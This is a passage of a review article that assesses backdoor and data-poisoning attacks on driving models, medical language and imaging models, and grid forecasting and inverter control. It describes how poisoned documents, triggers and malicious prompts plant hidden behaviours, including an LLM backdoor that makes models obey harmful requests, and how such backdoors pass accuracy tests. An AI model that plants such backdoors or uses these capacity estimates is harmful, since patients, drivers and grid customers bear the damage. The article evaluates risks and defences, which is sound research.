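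Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, made the most useful comparison between datasets and roads. Some of the researchers work for the Chinese carmaker Changan. The team assumed a stronger attacker, who can edit the training set and knows which model the developer will use, and poisoned 10% of the images. An attack that shifts the lanes sideways scored 74% on a dataset of city roads and 57% on 100 photographs of real cones, taken on closed roads by day and night. Simulated rain, blur or obstruction lowered the latter score to between 45% and 49%.

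Liao and colleagues use the same kind of point-by-point score, so 57% may overstate the real effect. Their model only analysed the photographs and did not steer a car, so no braking system or driver could intervene.

### Models that give driving advice in words

Some newer systems use a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and answers in text. Ni, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models*, planted backdoors in two general-purpose models of this kind and asked the models what a car should do in a given scene. The attacker in this experiment is the model's supplier, who has full access to the weights.

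Shown 100 real photographs of people holding a red balloon, one of the models, LLaVA-1.5, recommended sudden acceleration 92% of the time. The photographs covered various distances, which the paper does not break down, and no vehicle was driving. In the systems the paper considers, a conventional planner turns the model's advice into steering and speed. The experiment did not include that planner, and a planner that checks for obstacles might well override advice to accelerate towards a pedestrian.

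This backdoor was also fairly easy to remove. Ni and colleagues trained the poisoned model further on 3,000 clean images, and the success rate for another trigger, a football, fell as low as zero. A carmaker that fine-tunes a bought model on its own footage might remove a backdoor without knowing it. Backdoors in lane detectors seem harder to remove. When Liao and colleagues retrained theirs on clean data, the score dropped only from 74% to 64%, though the possible floor makes that figure hard to interpret.

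An attacker can make accidental activation less likely by requiring two triggers. The backdoor in *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) needs both graffiti on a wall and an instruction in a different language from the training instructions, such as Chinese instead of English. With 2.5% to 10% of the fine-tuning data poisoned, the attack succeeded on average in 87% of cases on the smaller of two driving models and 90% on the larger. An image generator added the graffiti to the pictures. On a real road, the attacker would need a wall along the route and some influence over the text that reaches the car's model, and it would be difficult to arrange both at the same moment.

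### A second sensor inside the same model

Many cars combine a camera with radar or with LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances. In *MOBA*, Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues (2025) tested whether a camera protects against a backdoor aimed at the LiDAR. Their trigger is a reflective plate disguised as a "Baby on Board" sign in the rear window of a car. In their scenario, the attacker releases a poisoned public dataset and has no access to the developer's training.

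The researchers poisoned 15% of the training data, altering only the laser measurements and labels, not the camera images. They then recorded about 500 real scenes with the sign on a parked or posed vehicle at various distances and angles.

 On a model that merges camera and laser data, the attack scored 95.9%.

That score is for making the model draw too small a box around the car. This is a milder failure than missing the car altogether, because a vehicle might still brake for the smaller box. A version of the attack that made the box disappear succeeded 95% of the time on a model that used only the laser. Neither test involved a car driving in response to the model's output.

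The camera did not help because it fed the same poisoned model, which had learned to follow the laser's trigger even when the camera image was correct. The camera would count as the clean, independent channel in the earlier redundancy calculation only if it had its own model, trained on other data, and that model's output could affect whether the car brakes.

### How far the results carry over to production cars

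The experiments differ most in what the attacker has to control and in which safeguards stood between the model and a collision.

| Study | Attacker's access | What the test used | Safeguards in the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuai and colleagues | Some fine-tuning clips | Edited footage, open-loop | None |
| Chen and colleagues | The whole training log | Simulator, closed-loop | None |
| Han and colleagues | Some images or labels | Datasets and two vehicles | None reported |
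| Liao and colleagues | Training set, knowledge of the model | Datasets and 100 road photographs | None |
| Ni and colleagues | The model itself | Datasets and real photographs | None |
| Wang and colleagues | Some fine-tuning data | Edited images | None reported |
| Chaturvedi and colleagues | A public dataset | About 500 real scenes | Second sensor, same model |

Production models probably share the weakness. Researchers have planted working backdoors in lane detectors of four different designs, in laser-based detectors, in a video forecaster and in language models. All of these models learn from examples, as do the models in production cars. Carmakers and their suppliers also buy labels, data and pretrained weights from outside, which gives outsiders the access that most of these attacks require.

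Standard tests might not reveal a backdoor. *Safety2Drive* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared its own driving benchmark with six others, including nuScenes and Waymo's, and found that none of the six contained a backdoor test. A carmaker's private tests may be more thorough, but a model with a backdoor could still do well on all six public ones.

The first reason to doubt that these attacks would work against a carmaker is the size of its dataset. Most of these studies poisoned between 2.5% and 15% of a small dataset, but 5% of the footage from millions of cars would be a huge amount to tamper with unnoticed. Han and colleagues needed to poison only 20 of 3,626 images, but their experiment cannot show whether 20 would be enough among millions. If the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, an assumption behind the medical estimates in the previous section, a large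 dataset protects a carmaker much less.

Production cars also get more chances to recover, because their sensors record an object in many frames as they approach it, and a trigger that works in one frame may fail in the next. In BadDreamer, the full failure rate fell from 86.2% to 64.8% when the test included clips with the rider in only some of the observed frames.

An attacker might also have easier options than planting a backdoor. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Crash*, diverted an untampered driving model from its route by showing changing images on a screen at the back of the vehicle ahead. In simulation, the victim ended up at the attacker's chosen destination on 34 of 39 routes. This attack requires no compromised supplier, but the attacker has to drive in front of each victim. A backdoor, once planted, will make every car with the same model react to the same object.

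A production driving model could very likely learn a backdoor and still pass ordinary accuracy tests. The 92.5% success rate comes from edited video and leaves out everything that happens after the planner's first decision, so it doesn't measure the chance that a real car would fail to brake for a rider. Testing a full-size car on a closed track, at normal speed and with its own emergency braking switched on, would be much better than testing on another dataset.

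The result of such a test would depend on the car. A radar-based emergency brake that works independently of the camera model could still stop the car for the rider missing from the forecast. It would do little if a false lane led the car off an empty road, where the driver is the main protection. The experiments apply most directly to a driverless car in which one learned model turns all the sensor data into a path, because a backdoor in that model could affect everything from perception to steering.

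## Experiments on medical AI

The driving experiments did not settle whether an attacker has to control a certain share of the training data or only a certain number of examples. Some of the best evidence on this comes from studies of large language models, which health systems are starting to build into clinical work. In medicine, a doctor often reviews a model's output before anyone acts on it, a safeguard that the driving tests lacked.

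### False medical articles in the training data

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) considered an attacker who posts false medical articles on the web and waits for AI developers to collect them. They trained their own language models on altered versions of The Pile, a public text collection that developers often use. GPT-3.5 wrote the false articles, some of which played down the risks of a procedure or recommended it for the wrong condition. Generating 50,000 articles cost less than $100.

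The first models had 1.3 billion parameters, and false articles made up 0.5% or 1% of their training tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The team later trained models with 4 billion parameters on about 105 billion tokens and lowered the share of false text. The smallest share that had a statistically significant effect was 0.001%. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes the team as reporting that replacing one million of 100 billion tokens with about 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation increased harmful content by 4.8%.

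To measure harm, the researchers gave each model an opening such as "side effects of" and the name of a vaccine. Reviewers then read hundreds of the models' passages and judged whether they could harm a patient. According to TechSpot, over 7% of the answers from the model with 0.001% poisoning contained incorrect information. The 4.8% increase is therefore probably in percentage points, from roughly 2.5% to a little over 7%. A relative increase of 4.8% would be only about a third of a percentage point, which is far too small to detect in hundreds of passages.

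The poisoned models did about as well as the clean ones on five standard medical benchmarks. These benchmarks consist of questions with fixed answers, such as multiple-choice questions from medical exams, so the model only has to rate the options, whereas the reviewers found the harm in free text. Two of the benchmarks also have fewer than 300 questions each, so chance alone can move a score by five or six percentage points in either direction. Models this small also tend to do little better than guessing on medical exams, so they have little accuracy to lose.

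Testers can usually detect crude poisoning by a drop in accuracy, as NIST notes, but only if they ask the right questions. This attack has no trigger, so a tester could have found the damage by asking the models open questions about vaccines.

Alber and colleagues proposed checking a model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database of relationships such as "aspirin may treat headache". Their graph held 416,302 relationships among 21,706 medical concepts. GPT-4 extracts the medical claims from an answer, and their program flags claims that the graph does not support. This check caught 91.9% of harmful passages, and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful.

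The check would do much worse in ordinary use. Its overall accuracy was 78.1%. Together, the three figures imply that about 71% of the test passages were harmful and that the check flagged more than half of the harmless ones. If only 7% of a model's answers were harmful, only about one in nine flagged answers would be harmful, and doctors would probably start ignoring the warnings.

The team also tried telling the model to follow evidence-based medicine, giving it relevant research abstracts, and training it further on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None of these measures significantly reduced the harmful content. However, the models had not learned to follow instructions, so a modern assistant might respond better.

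### Why 250 documents were enough

If the attack's success depends on the share of training text that is false, the attack becomes harder as training sets grow. Alber and colleagues estimated that an attacker would need 40,000 articles to have the same effect on a model trained on two trillion tokens, 20 times as many as in their experiment.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that one kind of backdoor does not follow this rule. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which consisted of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens. The backdoor worked if the model produced gibberish after the trigger but wrote normally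 without it.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the 600-million-parameter model. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and only 0.00016% for the largest.

Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which offsets the dilution of the poisoned examples. They also suspect that a model has to train on poisoned text in a certain number of steps. Another likely reason is that clean text rarely contains the trigger, so it does little to teach the model a different response.

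This last point may not apply to medical misinformation, because true articles about vaccines contradict false ones, so the ratio of true to false could matter. The 250-document result therefore does not show that the estimate of 40,000 articles is too high.

The researchers found the same pattern with two other backdoors. One made a model switch from English to German. The other, planted during fine-tuning, made a model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. In that experiment, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack.

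These findings do not establish that 250 documents could cause a particular clinical error. Almost any nonsense counts as success in the gibberish test, but a dangerous prescription has to be specific and plausible. For example, an attacker who wanted a model to overlook penicillin allergies only in notes from one clinic would have to teach it both the condition and the error, while ensuring that it still handled allergies correctly everywhere else. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour requires more poisoned data.

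Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. In one of Abtahi and colleagues' hypothetical scenarios, an insider adds the same number of poisoned images, 250, to a million-image radiology dataset. Souly and colleagues tested only text, so their result is weak support for that figure.

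*Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (2024) describes the other route, editing the finished model directly. Changing 1.1% of the model's weights planted false medical facts while it still performed well on other biomedical tasks, which the team confirmed with 1,025 false facts. A dishonest model supplier could more realistically carry out this attack than a stranger who posts articles on the web.

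### Backdoors in models that read images

Hospitals and manufacturers can adapt a pretrained imaging model without retraining it. Some of these models convert images and written descriptions into lists of numbers, then choose the description whose numbers best match the image's. In a method called prompt learning, a developer adds a few adjustable numbers to the descriptions and tunes only those numbers on a small set of labelled images. The tuned "prompt" is a small file that is easy to share.

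In *BAPLe++*, Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in these prompts. In their scenario, the attacker is either a company that tunes a prompt for a customer or someone who posts one on a public site such as Hugging Face. The attacker tunes the prompt together with the trigger, which consists of faint noise across the whole image and a small square patch in the bottom-left corner.

The researchers used 32 training images per class and poisoned 5% of the data. They tested four pretrained models on three sets of chest X-rays (COVID, RSNA18 and MIMIC) and three sets of tissue images (Kather, PanNuke and DigestPath):

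| Model and dataset | Accuracy with clean prompt | Accuracy with poisoned prompt, no trigger | Attack success rate | Attack success rate after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP, COVID | 82.2% | 81.3% | 99.6% | 5.1% |
| MedCLIP, RSNA18 | 60.3% | 61.0% | 99.5% | 33.4% |
| MedCLIP, MIMIC | 58.5% | 47.2% | 99.1% | 19.2% |
| BioMedCLIP, COVID | 84.3% | 84.1% | 100.0% | 54.4% |
| BioMedCLIP, RSNA18 | 58.2% | 63.6% | 99.9% | 30.8% |
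| BioMedCLIP, MIMIC | 35.1% | 36.8% | 99.6% | 42.5% |
| PLIP, Kather | 90.8% | 87.8% | 98.2% | 21.2% |
| PLIP, PanNuke | 81.1% | 83.4% | 96.4% | 46.6% |
| PLIP, DigestPath | 92.0% | 90.2% | 96.8% | 36.9% |
| QuiltNet, Kather | 89.9% | 89.3% | 95.5% | 66.6% |
| QuiltNet, PanNuke | 82.9% | 81.0% | 90.5% | 51.6% |
| QuiltNet, DigestPath | 90.6% | 90.3% | 82.0% | 66.4% |

After poisoning, accuracy on clean images usually stayed within about three percentage points of accuracy with a clean prompt, so a buyer or premarket reviewer who checked only accuracy would probably not notice the poisoning. The exception was MedCLIP on MIMIC, where accuracy fell by more than 11 points. The comparison is slightly rough because the clean-prompt figures come from an earlier study. Some of these models are also too inaccurate for clinical use. BioMedCLIP, for example, classifies only about a third of the MIMIC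 images correctly, with or without poisoning.

Khan and colleagues tried to repair a suspect prompt by training a new one on a small set of clean images while pushing it to differ from the original. This worked very well for MedCLIP on COVID images, but in five of the twelve cases the trigger still succeeded about half the time or more. Some of the remaining successes may be ordinary errors, since a weak model often picks the wrong class without any trigger.

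Some poisoned prompts also worked on a model other than the one they were made for. Backdoors made for MedCLIP stayed almost fully effective on BioMedCLIP, but those made for BioMedCLIP were much weaker on MedCLIP. Two hospitals using different pretrained models could therefore share a backdoor if they downloaded the same prompt.

Adding the trigger is the hardest part of this attack to carry out in a hospital. Someone has to add the noise and the patch to a patient's image after the scan, which requires access to the scanner, the archive or the network between them. An attacker with that access could try to edit the tumour out of the image instead. A backdoor trigger can be much less conspicuous than that edit, although a radiologist might see the patch.

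Two smaller experiments tested other kinds of output. *BadToken* (2025) used a model that describes chest X-rays in words. When the trigger was present, the model described the image normally but added advice to take a particular medicine in 98% of 50 tests. It also gave this advice for one image without the trigger. The medicine had the made-up name "badtoken", so the experiment cannot show whether a doctor would follow a more believable recommendation.

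*Birds look like cars* (2025) tested an attack on a classifier that shows which parts of an image led to its answer. The attack changed about 85% of the classifier's predictions on skin lesion images and bone X-rays that contained a trigger, even though the test used four different triggers and placed them in random corners. The study also compared the explanations for images with and without triggers. If an attacker can keep these explanations alike, a doctor who checks them will get no warning.

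### Models that control treatment

An error in a treatment device can reach the patient before anyone reviews it. Few experiments have tested such devices, and none seems to have poisoned the training data of a model that sets insulin doses. The closest experiment replaced the whole model with a malicious one.

Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues (2024), in *GlucOS*, built an insulin delivery system for people with type 1 diabetes. Every five minutes, a model uses recent glucose readings to choose a dose, and a pump delivers it. Too much insulin can kill within hours. They ran the system on 21 virtual patients in a simulator, then had a malicious model give ten times the normal dose. The average share of time patients spent in the healthy glucose range fell from 88.44% to zero, and their glucose stayed dangerously low throughout.

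The team then added an independent limit. A second, much simpler program calculates a safe dose from the current glucose reading and the insulin already in the body. The main model may give at most three hours' worth of background insulin, the amount a person needs even without eating, more than this program would. With the limit, patients under the same attack spent 78.22% of their time in the healthy range, above the recommended minimum of 70%. In normal use, the limit reduced time in range only slightly, from 93.49% to 92.88% for adults with the uncompromised model.

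This is strong evidence that a simple limit can contain a crude attack. But the researchers tested only extreme errors. A model that regularly gave slightly too much insulin while staying within the limit might do more damage than one that tried to give ten times the dose.

The limit also depends on glucose readings that nobody has falsified, which Venugopalan and colleagues assumed. *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems* (2024) describes an attack on the Bluetooth link between a glucose sensor and a phone app. False readings made the app's prediction model report high glucose, in some cases 100% of the time, which could cause a fatal overdose. In *Toward Trustworthy Diabetes Technologies*, a smartphone app overwrote the readings of a commercial sensor on a test rig. Both attacks leave the model unaltered. If a supplier delivered a compromised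 sensor, the dosing model and the safety program would receive the same false reading, a common-cause failure.

At the time of the GlucOS study, no automated insulin system used a deep neural network, the kind of model tested in most backdoor experiments. Existing systems relied on simpler statistical methods, partly because an unexplained error could have severe consequences.

### From a missed tumour to a late diagnosis

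Suppose a backdoored program reports that a chest scan is normal when the scan shows an early lung tumour. Whether this harms the patient depends first on how the hospital uses the program. A radiologist who reads the scan before seeing the program's answer may still find the tumour. If the answer is on the screen from the start, the radiologist may search less carefully, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. If the hospital lets the program dismiss scans it labels normal, nobody will look at this one.

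A hypothetical example shows why the radiologist is only a partial safeguard. In this example, radiologists miss 20% of early tumours when they read alone and 40% when they have just seen a false "normal" from the program. If the attack success rate is 99%, the program will hide almost every tumour in the triggered scans, but the radiologists will still find about 60% of them. The attack success rate therefore greatly overstates how many tumours go undetected, although radiologists miss twice as many as they would without the program. A hospital could measure its own radiologists' miss rate by giving them test scans with deliberately wrong program answers.

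A missed tumour usually comes to light only when the patient develops symptoms or has another scan, perhaps a year or more later. Even then, the hospital may not recognise a pattern. Suppose the backdoor affects one group of patients, in which 20 people a year have an early tumour, and radiologists miss eight of these tumours instead of the usual four. At the normal miss rate, there is about a 3% chance of eight or more misses in a year. A hospital that tracks ten such groups would therefore expect one of them to have that many misses by chance about once every three years.

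In the 250-image scenario, Abtahi and colleagues suppose that the program misses cancers mainly in certain demographic groups. The errors resemble existing inequalities in health care, and nobody discovers the cause until researchers review old records years later. Such a long delay is believable given the arithmetic. Pooling records from many hospitals would reveal the pattern sooner if the records included which program and version each radiologist used. Otherwise, each case would look like an ordinary human mistake, because a radiologist signed the report.

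## Simulations of attacks on power system AI and connected inverters

A radiologist often checks a model's answer before it affects a patient. Fewer people make such checks on a power network, where supply must match demand from second to second and software makes many of the decisions. However, the network has automatic protection that responds to measurements rather than forecasts. Nearly all the evidence on attacks against power system AI and connected inverters comes from simulations, and the results depend heavily on which reserves and protections the researchers included.

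### Forecasts, schedules and the protection beneath them

Learned models are used in grid operation mainly to make forecasts. *Mind the Intention* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift from statistical methods to neural networks for predicting the output of solar panels and other small energy sources. An optimisation program then turns the forecast into a schedule, as in the earlier example of home batteries and chargers.

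Large grids work in a similar way. In Australia's electricity markets, the operator forecasts demand and chooses the cheapest way to meet it every five minutes, while keeping some capacity in reserve, according to Hui, Karumba and colleagues (2025), in *Destabilizing Power Grid and Energy Market by Cyberattacks on Smart Inverters*. They do not say how much of the forecasting relies on machine learning.

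If supply falls short, the grid's frequency drops below its normal 50 Hz, and standby generators and batteries increase their output within seconds. In the Australian state that Hui and colleagues studied, an automatic scheme disconnects 15% of demand if the frequency still falls to 48.75 Hz. It disconnects another 15% for each further drop of 0.25 Hz, up to a total of 75%. A backdoored forecasting model cannot disable this scheme, but an attacker who triggers it still cuts off customers' power.

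### From a false forecast to a wrong schedule

Chen, Xie and colleagues built GridTroj, a backdoor for models that forecast local energy supply. Their models read the previous one, three or seven days of data in 15-minute steps and predict the next 24 hours. When the trigger is present, the model predicts a false pattern the attacker chose.

A large forecasting error may do little harm if it comes at an unimportant time of day. GridTroj therefore first identifies the forecast hours that most affect the operator's results. It then searches past data for a real pattern that would be especially damaging if the operator planned for it by mistake, and adjusts that pattern slightly. Starting from a real pattern also makes the false forecast look plausible, whereas two earlier backdoor methods sometimes predicted solar power at night.

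The researchers tested GridTroj on three tasks. In voltage control, the program adjusts equipment to keep voltages within limits and reduce line losses. In economic dispatch, it buys power and runs batteries as cheaply as possible. The third task combines both and adds electric car charging. For each task, the researchers ran 200 scenarios on each of four standard test networks. The networks had 13, 33, 69 and 123 buses, the points where lines and equipment connect.

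In each scenario, the program made a plan from the forecast, and the researchers calculated what would happen under the true conditions. The "gap" is how much worse the result was than the best possible plan, so 0.1 means 10% worse. A violation is a voltage more than 5% above or below its normal value. The averages over the four networks were:

| Task | Gap, clean model | Gap, GridTroj | Violations, clean model | Violations, GridTroj |
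|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage control | 0.110 | 0.873 | 0.124% | 0.795% |
| Economic dispatch | 0.013 | 0.185 | 0.066% | 0.278% |
| Combined, with car charging | 0.031 | 0.278 | 0.142% | 0.483% |

The economic dispatch result is the easiest to interpret, with operating costs 18.5% above the optimum instead of 1.3%. The much larger voltage control gap doesn't mean a utility's bills would rise by 87%, because that score adds line losses to penalties for bad voltages. Violations became about six times as common in that task but still affected fewer than one voltage in a hundred. The averages don't show how far outside the limits those voltages were, which strongly affects whether equipment would be damaged.

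Choosing the target by its effect on the grid made a clear difference. BadTime, an earlier method that aims only to make the forecast match a preset false pattern, produced an average gap of 0.599 in voltage control. GridTroj was also hard to notice. On clean data from the 33-bus network, the backdoored model's mean squared error was 0.050, compared with 0.046 for a clean model, and two programs that look for anomalies in the data did no better than chance at detecting the poisoning.

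### Why storage and charging failed in the 33-bus case

Chen, Xie and colleagues traced one attack through the combined task on the 33-bus network. The backdoored model predicted too much solar power. Two of the main voltage controls, the transformer's tap (which sets its output voltage) and the capacitors, kept the same settings, but the storage and charging schedules became much worse. The batteries charged too little before the evening, when many drivers wanted to fast-charge their cars, so the network ran short and had to buy power at peak prices.

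The outcome depends on whether the operator can reduce car charging at short notice. If it can, the network stays within its limits, but some drivers get less charge than they wanted and the operator pays more. Otherwise, the charging overloads the network. In that version of the simulation, the optimisation program returned "infeasible", meaning that no available plan could satisfy all the constraints. The researchers call this a severe security failure, but they did not simulate what the protection equipment would do or how many customers would lose power.

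The test probably overstates the damage to an operator that updates its plans during the day, because the program made some decisions, including the charging plan, a day ahead and kept them fixed. An operator that compared the forecast with actual solar output at noon would have several hours to charge the batteries before evening.

### The trigger has to reach the forecasting model

A forecasting model's input is a record of recent measurements, so the trigger has to be a small distortion in that record rather than an object placed in front of a camera, such as a yellow square. The attacker therefore has to poison the training data and later alter the live readings, perhaps through a compromised meter or the company that collects the data.

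An attacker may need to alter more than one reading. When the model used three days of history, GridTroj worked best with a trigger in each day, which raised the gap in the combined task to 0.278, from 0.235 with a single trigger. To do this, the attacker would need to control the data for all three days without being noticed. Someone with that access could also falsify readings without planting a backdoor, but the backdoor makes the effect of small distortions larger and more predictable.

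A company that supplies both the forecasting model and its data feed would have all the access this attack requires. The experiment fits such a supplier better than an outsider who adds a few false records to a dataset. Chen, Xie and colleagues assume that the attacker does not know the design of the victim's model, but their method trains the forecasting model and the trigger generator together, in alternating steps. The attacker also needs to know how a forecast affects the operator's costs, which an outsider might find hard to learn.

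### A training partner that teaches a backdoor

Another kind of model learns to make decisions through reinforcement learning, by trying actions and receiving rewards. A battery controller could learn this way by competing against other programs in a simulated electricity market. If the developer downloads those programs from an outside source, they become part of the AI supply chain.

*Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2026; first posted in 2025) showed that such a training partner can plant a backdoor without access to the victim's data, rewards or code. The malicious partner occasionally gives a signal, such as doing nothing for four steps. If the victim responds with the action the attacker wants, the partner starts losing on purpose. The victim then receives a higher reward and learns to repeat that response to the signal.

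When the signal rate was set to 3% during training, the backdoor worked 31% to 91% of the time, depending on the game, the training method and the type of network. It worked best in a boxing game, where the victim's average score fell from 82.6 to 13.1 when its opponent spent 30% of the time giving the signal. Further training against honest opponents helped only a little. In another game, 128,000 extra steps reduced the backdoor's success rate from 83.2% to 69.5%.

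All these tests used video games and other simple simulated environments, not a power grid. The attack requires the malicious partner to detect whether the victim has responded. In the games, it could infer the victim's last move with more than 99.5% accuracy, but in a market with thousands of batteries, one battery's response might be impossible to pick out. To use the backdoor later, the attacker would also have to send the signal through something the controller observes on the real grid. The study is good evidence that developers should treat downloaded training partners as untrusted components, but it provides little evidence about how likely a battery controller is to fail.

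### Many inverters switching at once

An attacker may be able to compromise an inverter without deceiving a model. The International Energy Agency's *Inverter supply chains and cybersecurity* (2026) describes the inverter as the control point of a solar or battery installation. A manufacturer could build a backdoor into it, or an attacker could put malicious code into a later update.

Many manufacturers also run cloud services that let owners monitor and control their equipment. Anyone who takes over such a service could order all the connected devices to stop supplying power at the same moment, as Goerke, Märtz and Baumgart (2024) point out in *Who Controls Your Power Grid?* A malicious update could also reach inverters gradually over several weeks but contain a date on which they all switch off, so the attacker would not need a connection to them that day.

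SolarPower Europe's *Solutions for PV Cyber Risks to Grid Stability* (2025), a report by the consultancy DNV for the solar industry's trade association, found that over a dozen manufacturers each control significantly more than 3 GW of installed inverter capacity. China had about 80% of the world's inverter manufacturing capacity in 2025, according to the IEA. Several governments have started to restrict equipment from suppliers they consider risky.

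*The gigantic and unregulated power plants in the cloud*, an essay on Dutch solar power, argues that governments should either remove this central control or regulate the companies that have it as energy companies. It also quotes the Dutch government's reply that a problem is "very unlikely". That reply is about whether anyone would carry out the attack, which simulations cannot settle, although they can estimate how much capacity an attacker would need.

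### How fast the frequency falls

When a grid suddenly loses generation, the shortfall initially comes out of the kinetic energy of its spinning generators, which slow down. The frequency falls with their speed. Kinetic energy depends on the square of the speed, so a 1% fall in speed releases about 2% of the energy. This is where the 2 comes from in the formula for the initial rate of change:

df/dt = ΔP·f₀/(2E)

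Here ΔP is the change in generation relative to demand, f₀ is the normal frequency and E is the stored kinetic energy. Suppose a 50 Hz grid has 20 GW·s of stored energy and loses 0.5 GW, so ΔP is −0.5:

df/dt = −0.5 × 50/(2 × 20) = −0.625 Hz per second

At that rate, the frequency would reach 49 Hz in 1.6 seconds and 48.75 Hz in two. In practice, the fall would slow as reserves started to respond. If the grid had only 10 GW·s of stored energy, the frequency would initially fall twice as fast.

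Solar panels have no spinning parts, so a grid that runs mostly on solar power at midday may have little stored kinetic energy when an attacker can switch off the most solar capacity. The speed of the loss also matters. If the same 0.5 GW disappeared gradually over ten minutes, operators could replace much of it through ordinary dispatch.

### How much capacity an attacker would need

Hui and colleagues applied this formula to market data from one Australian state for the year ending in September 2024. They added the standby generators and batteries, each with its own response time, and an estimate of the energy stored in customers' spinning machinery. Rooftop solar sometimes supplied about 75% of demand at noon, but the reserves could replace as little as 10% to 15% of it, because the operator plans for accidents such as the failure of a large power station.

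At 11 am on 9 December 2023, for example, demand was 2.67 GW, rooftop solar supplied 1.93 GW, and reserves were 0.22 GW. Switching off 0.24 GW of the solar, about 12%, lowered the simulated frequency to 48.75 Hz in 4.4 seconds. In the other cases that Hui and colleagues list, losses of 0.20 to 0.24 GW had the same effect within nine seconds. Suddenly switching on 0.15 to 0.22 GW of solar could also raise the frequency to 52 Hz, at which point some generators have to disconnect.

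These results follow partly from how the researchers designed the test. They made each attack 10% larger than the available reserves, so the reserves could not fill the gap even at full output. The model also seems to leave out the slight fall in demand that occurs when motors slow down. In the December example, a 1% fall in demand would be about 0.027 GW, enough to cover the remaining shortfall of roughly 0.02 GW. The fall in demand might still come too late, because the reserves need several seconds to reach full output.

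A fall to 48.75 Hz might not black out the whole state. Disconnecting 15% of demand would reduce the load by about 0.4 GW, more than the supply the attacker had removed, so the frequency would probably stop falling there. But some of the disconnected streets might be exporting solar power at noon, in which case the grid would lose their generation too.

The speed of the loss matters greatly. In Western Australia in March 2021, fast-moving cloud cut rooftop solar output by around 0.3 GW within a few minutes. This was more than the simulated attacks removed, but the frequency fell only to 49.5 Hz. An attacker therefore has to switch off the inverters almost simultaneously, and Hui and colleagues note that operators might detect the coordination. They also found that an attacker could use public market and weather data to predict when the grid would be most vulnerable, and wait until then.

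### Larger and smaller grids

The connected European grid is much bigger and keeps 3 GW of fast reserve, which must reach full power within 30 seconds. Goerke and colleagues explain that a sudden loss of more than 3 GW would push the frequency more than 0.2 Hz from normal, beyond what this reserve can correct. They cite an earlier simulation in which an attacker needed to control 4.5 GW of demand to bring the frequency below 49 Hz, where load shedding begins. (Hui and colleagues give 4.5 GW as the size of the European reserve, but this appears to be a mistake.)

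SolarPower Europe reports that DNV's simulations suggest a targeted compromise of 3 GW could have "significant implications" for the grid. This is less specific than predicting a blackout, and 3 GW is also the size of the fast reserve. At 5 kW per home, an attacker would need about 600,000 homes to control 3 GW and 900,000 to control 4.5 GW. Compromising that many homes one at a time would be very difficult, but much less so through a manufacturer that can already reach them all.

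Far fewer devices can cut power to a single neighbourhood. Goerke and colleagues consider a typical German transformer that serves 110 to 230 households. An extra 969 kW of demand, or about 88 cars charging at 11 kW each, would blow its fuses within a few minutes when demand is otherwise low. The fuses would protect the transformer, but the homes would lose power.

Raymaker, Asiamah and colleagues (2026) examined voltage instead of frequency in *Grid Trouble in Paradise*. They searched internet scans for publicly reachable solar equipment and found 571 vulnerable devices on the Hawaiian island of Oahu, with a total capacity of 41.1 MW. They added these to a standard model of the island's grid, which has 37 buses, 89 lines and a peak demand of 1,100 MW. The attacker controlled capacity equal to less than 4% of peak demand.

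Inverters can affect voltage because they control reactive power as well as the active power that does useful work. Reactive power flows back and forth between equipment and the grid during each cycle, and too little or too much of it in one place pulls the local voltage down or up. For each bus and line, Raymaker and colleagues calculated the worst that an attacker with control of all 41.1 MW could do:

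- At 18 of the 37 buses, the voltage could fall more than 20% below normal, and the lowest was 27% below. The permitted limit is 10%.
- At four buses, the voltage could rise slightly above the upper limit.
- Six of the 89 lines could carry more than their rated current, by up to 12%.

These are separate worst cases, and one attack could not produce them all at once. The model let other generators adjust their output and voltage, but it left out protection schemes that disconnect demand when voltage is low. It also described only steady conditions, so it cannot show whether the frequency would collapse in the first few seconds. The calculation could return any set of voltages that satisfied the equations, which may include some that a real grid would never settle at. A 27% voltage drop from such a small share of capacity is surprising enough to warrant checking with a second-by-second simulation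 of the grid.

The Oahu results depend strongly on how many devices the attacker controls. Four lines could be overloaded when the attacker had 30% of the exposed capacity, and low voltages first appeared at 40%, or about 16 MW. Taking devices off the public internet could therefore remove much of this risk. It would not help against a malicious update, because the manufacturer would still have access to the devices.

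*Environmental Rate Manipulation Attacks on Power Grid Security* (2025) simulated an attack on solar inverters in a network with about 2.6 MW of demand, roughly that of a small town. After a generator disconnected, the frequency fell steadily and the voltage began to collapse at about 60 seconds, ending in a blackout. The other generators had too little spare capacity to stabilise the frequency at peak demand, so the result is relevant to a small, isolated grid but should not be scaled up to a country with gigawatts of reserve.

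### When an AI scheduler controls the devices

The inverter simulations also apply to AI that controls large numbers of batteries, because the grid responds the same way whether a command comes from malicious firmware or a backdoored model. Suppose a company's scheduling model controls 20,000 home batteries of 5 kW each. If they all switch from full discharge to full charge, the grid loses 0.1 GW of supply and gains 0.1 GW of demand, a total change of 0.2 GW. That is about as large as the attacks that caused load shedding in the Australian simulation.

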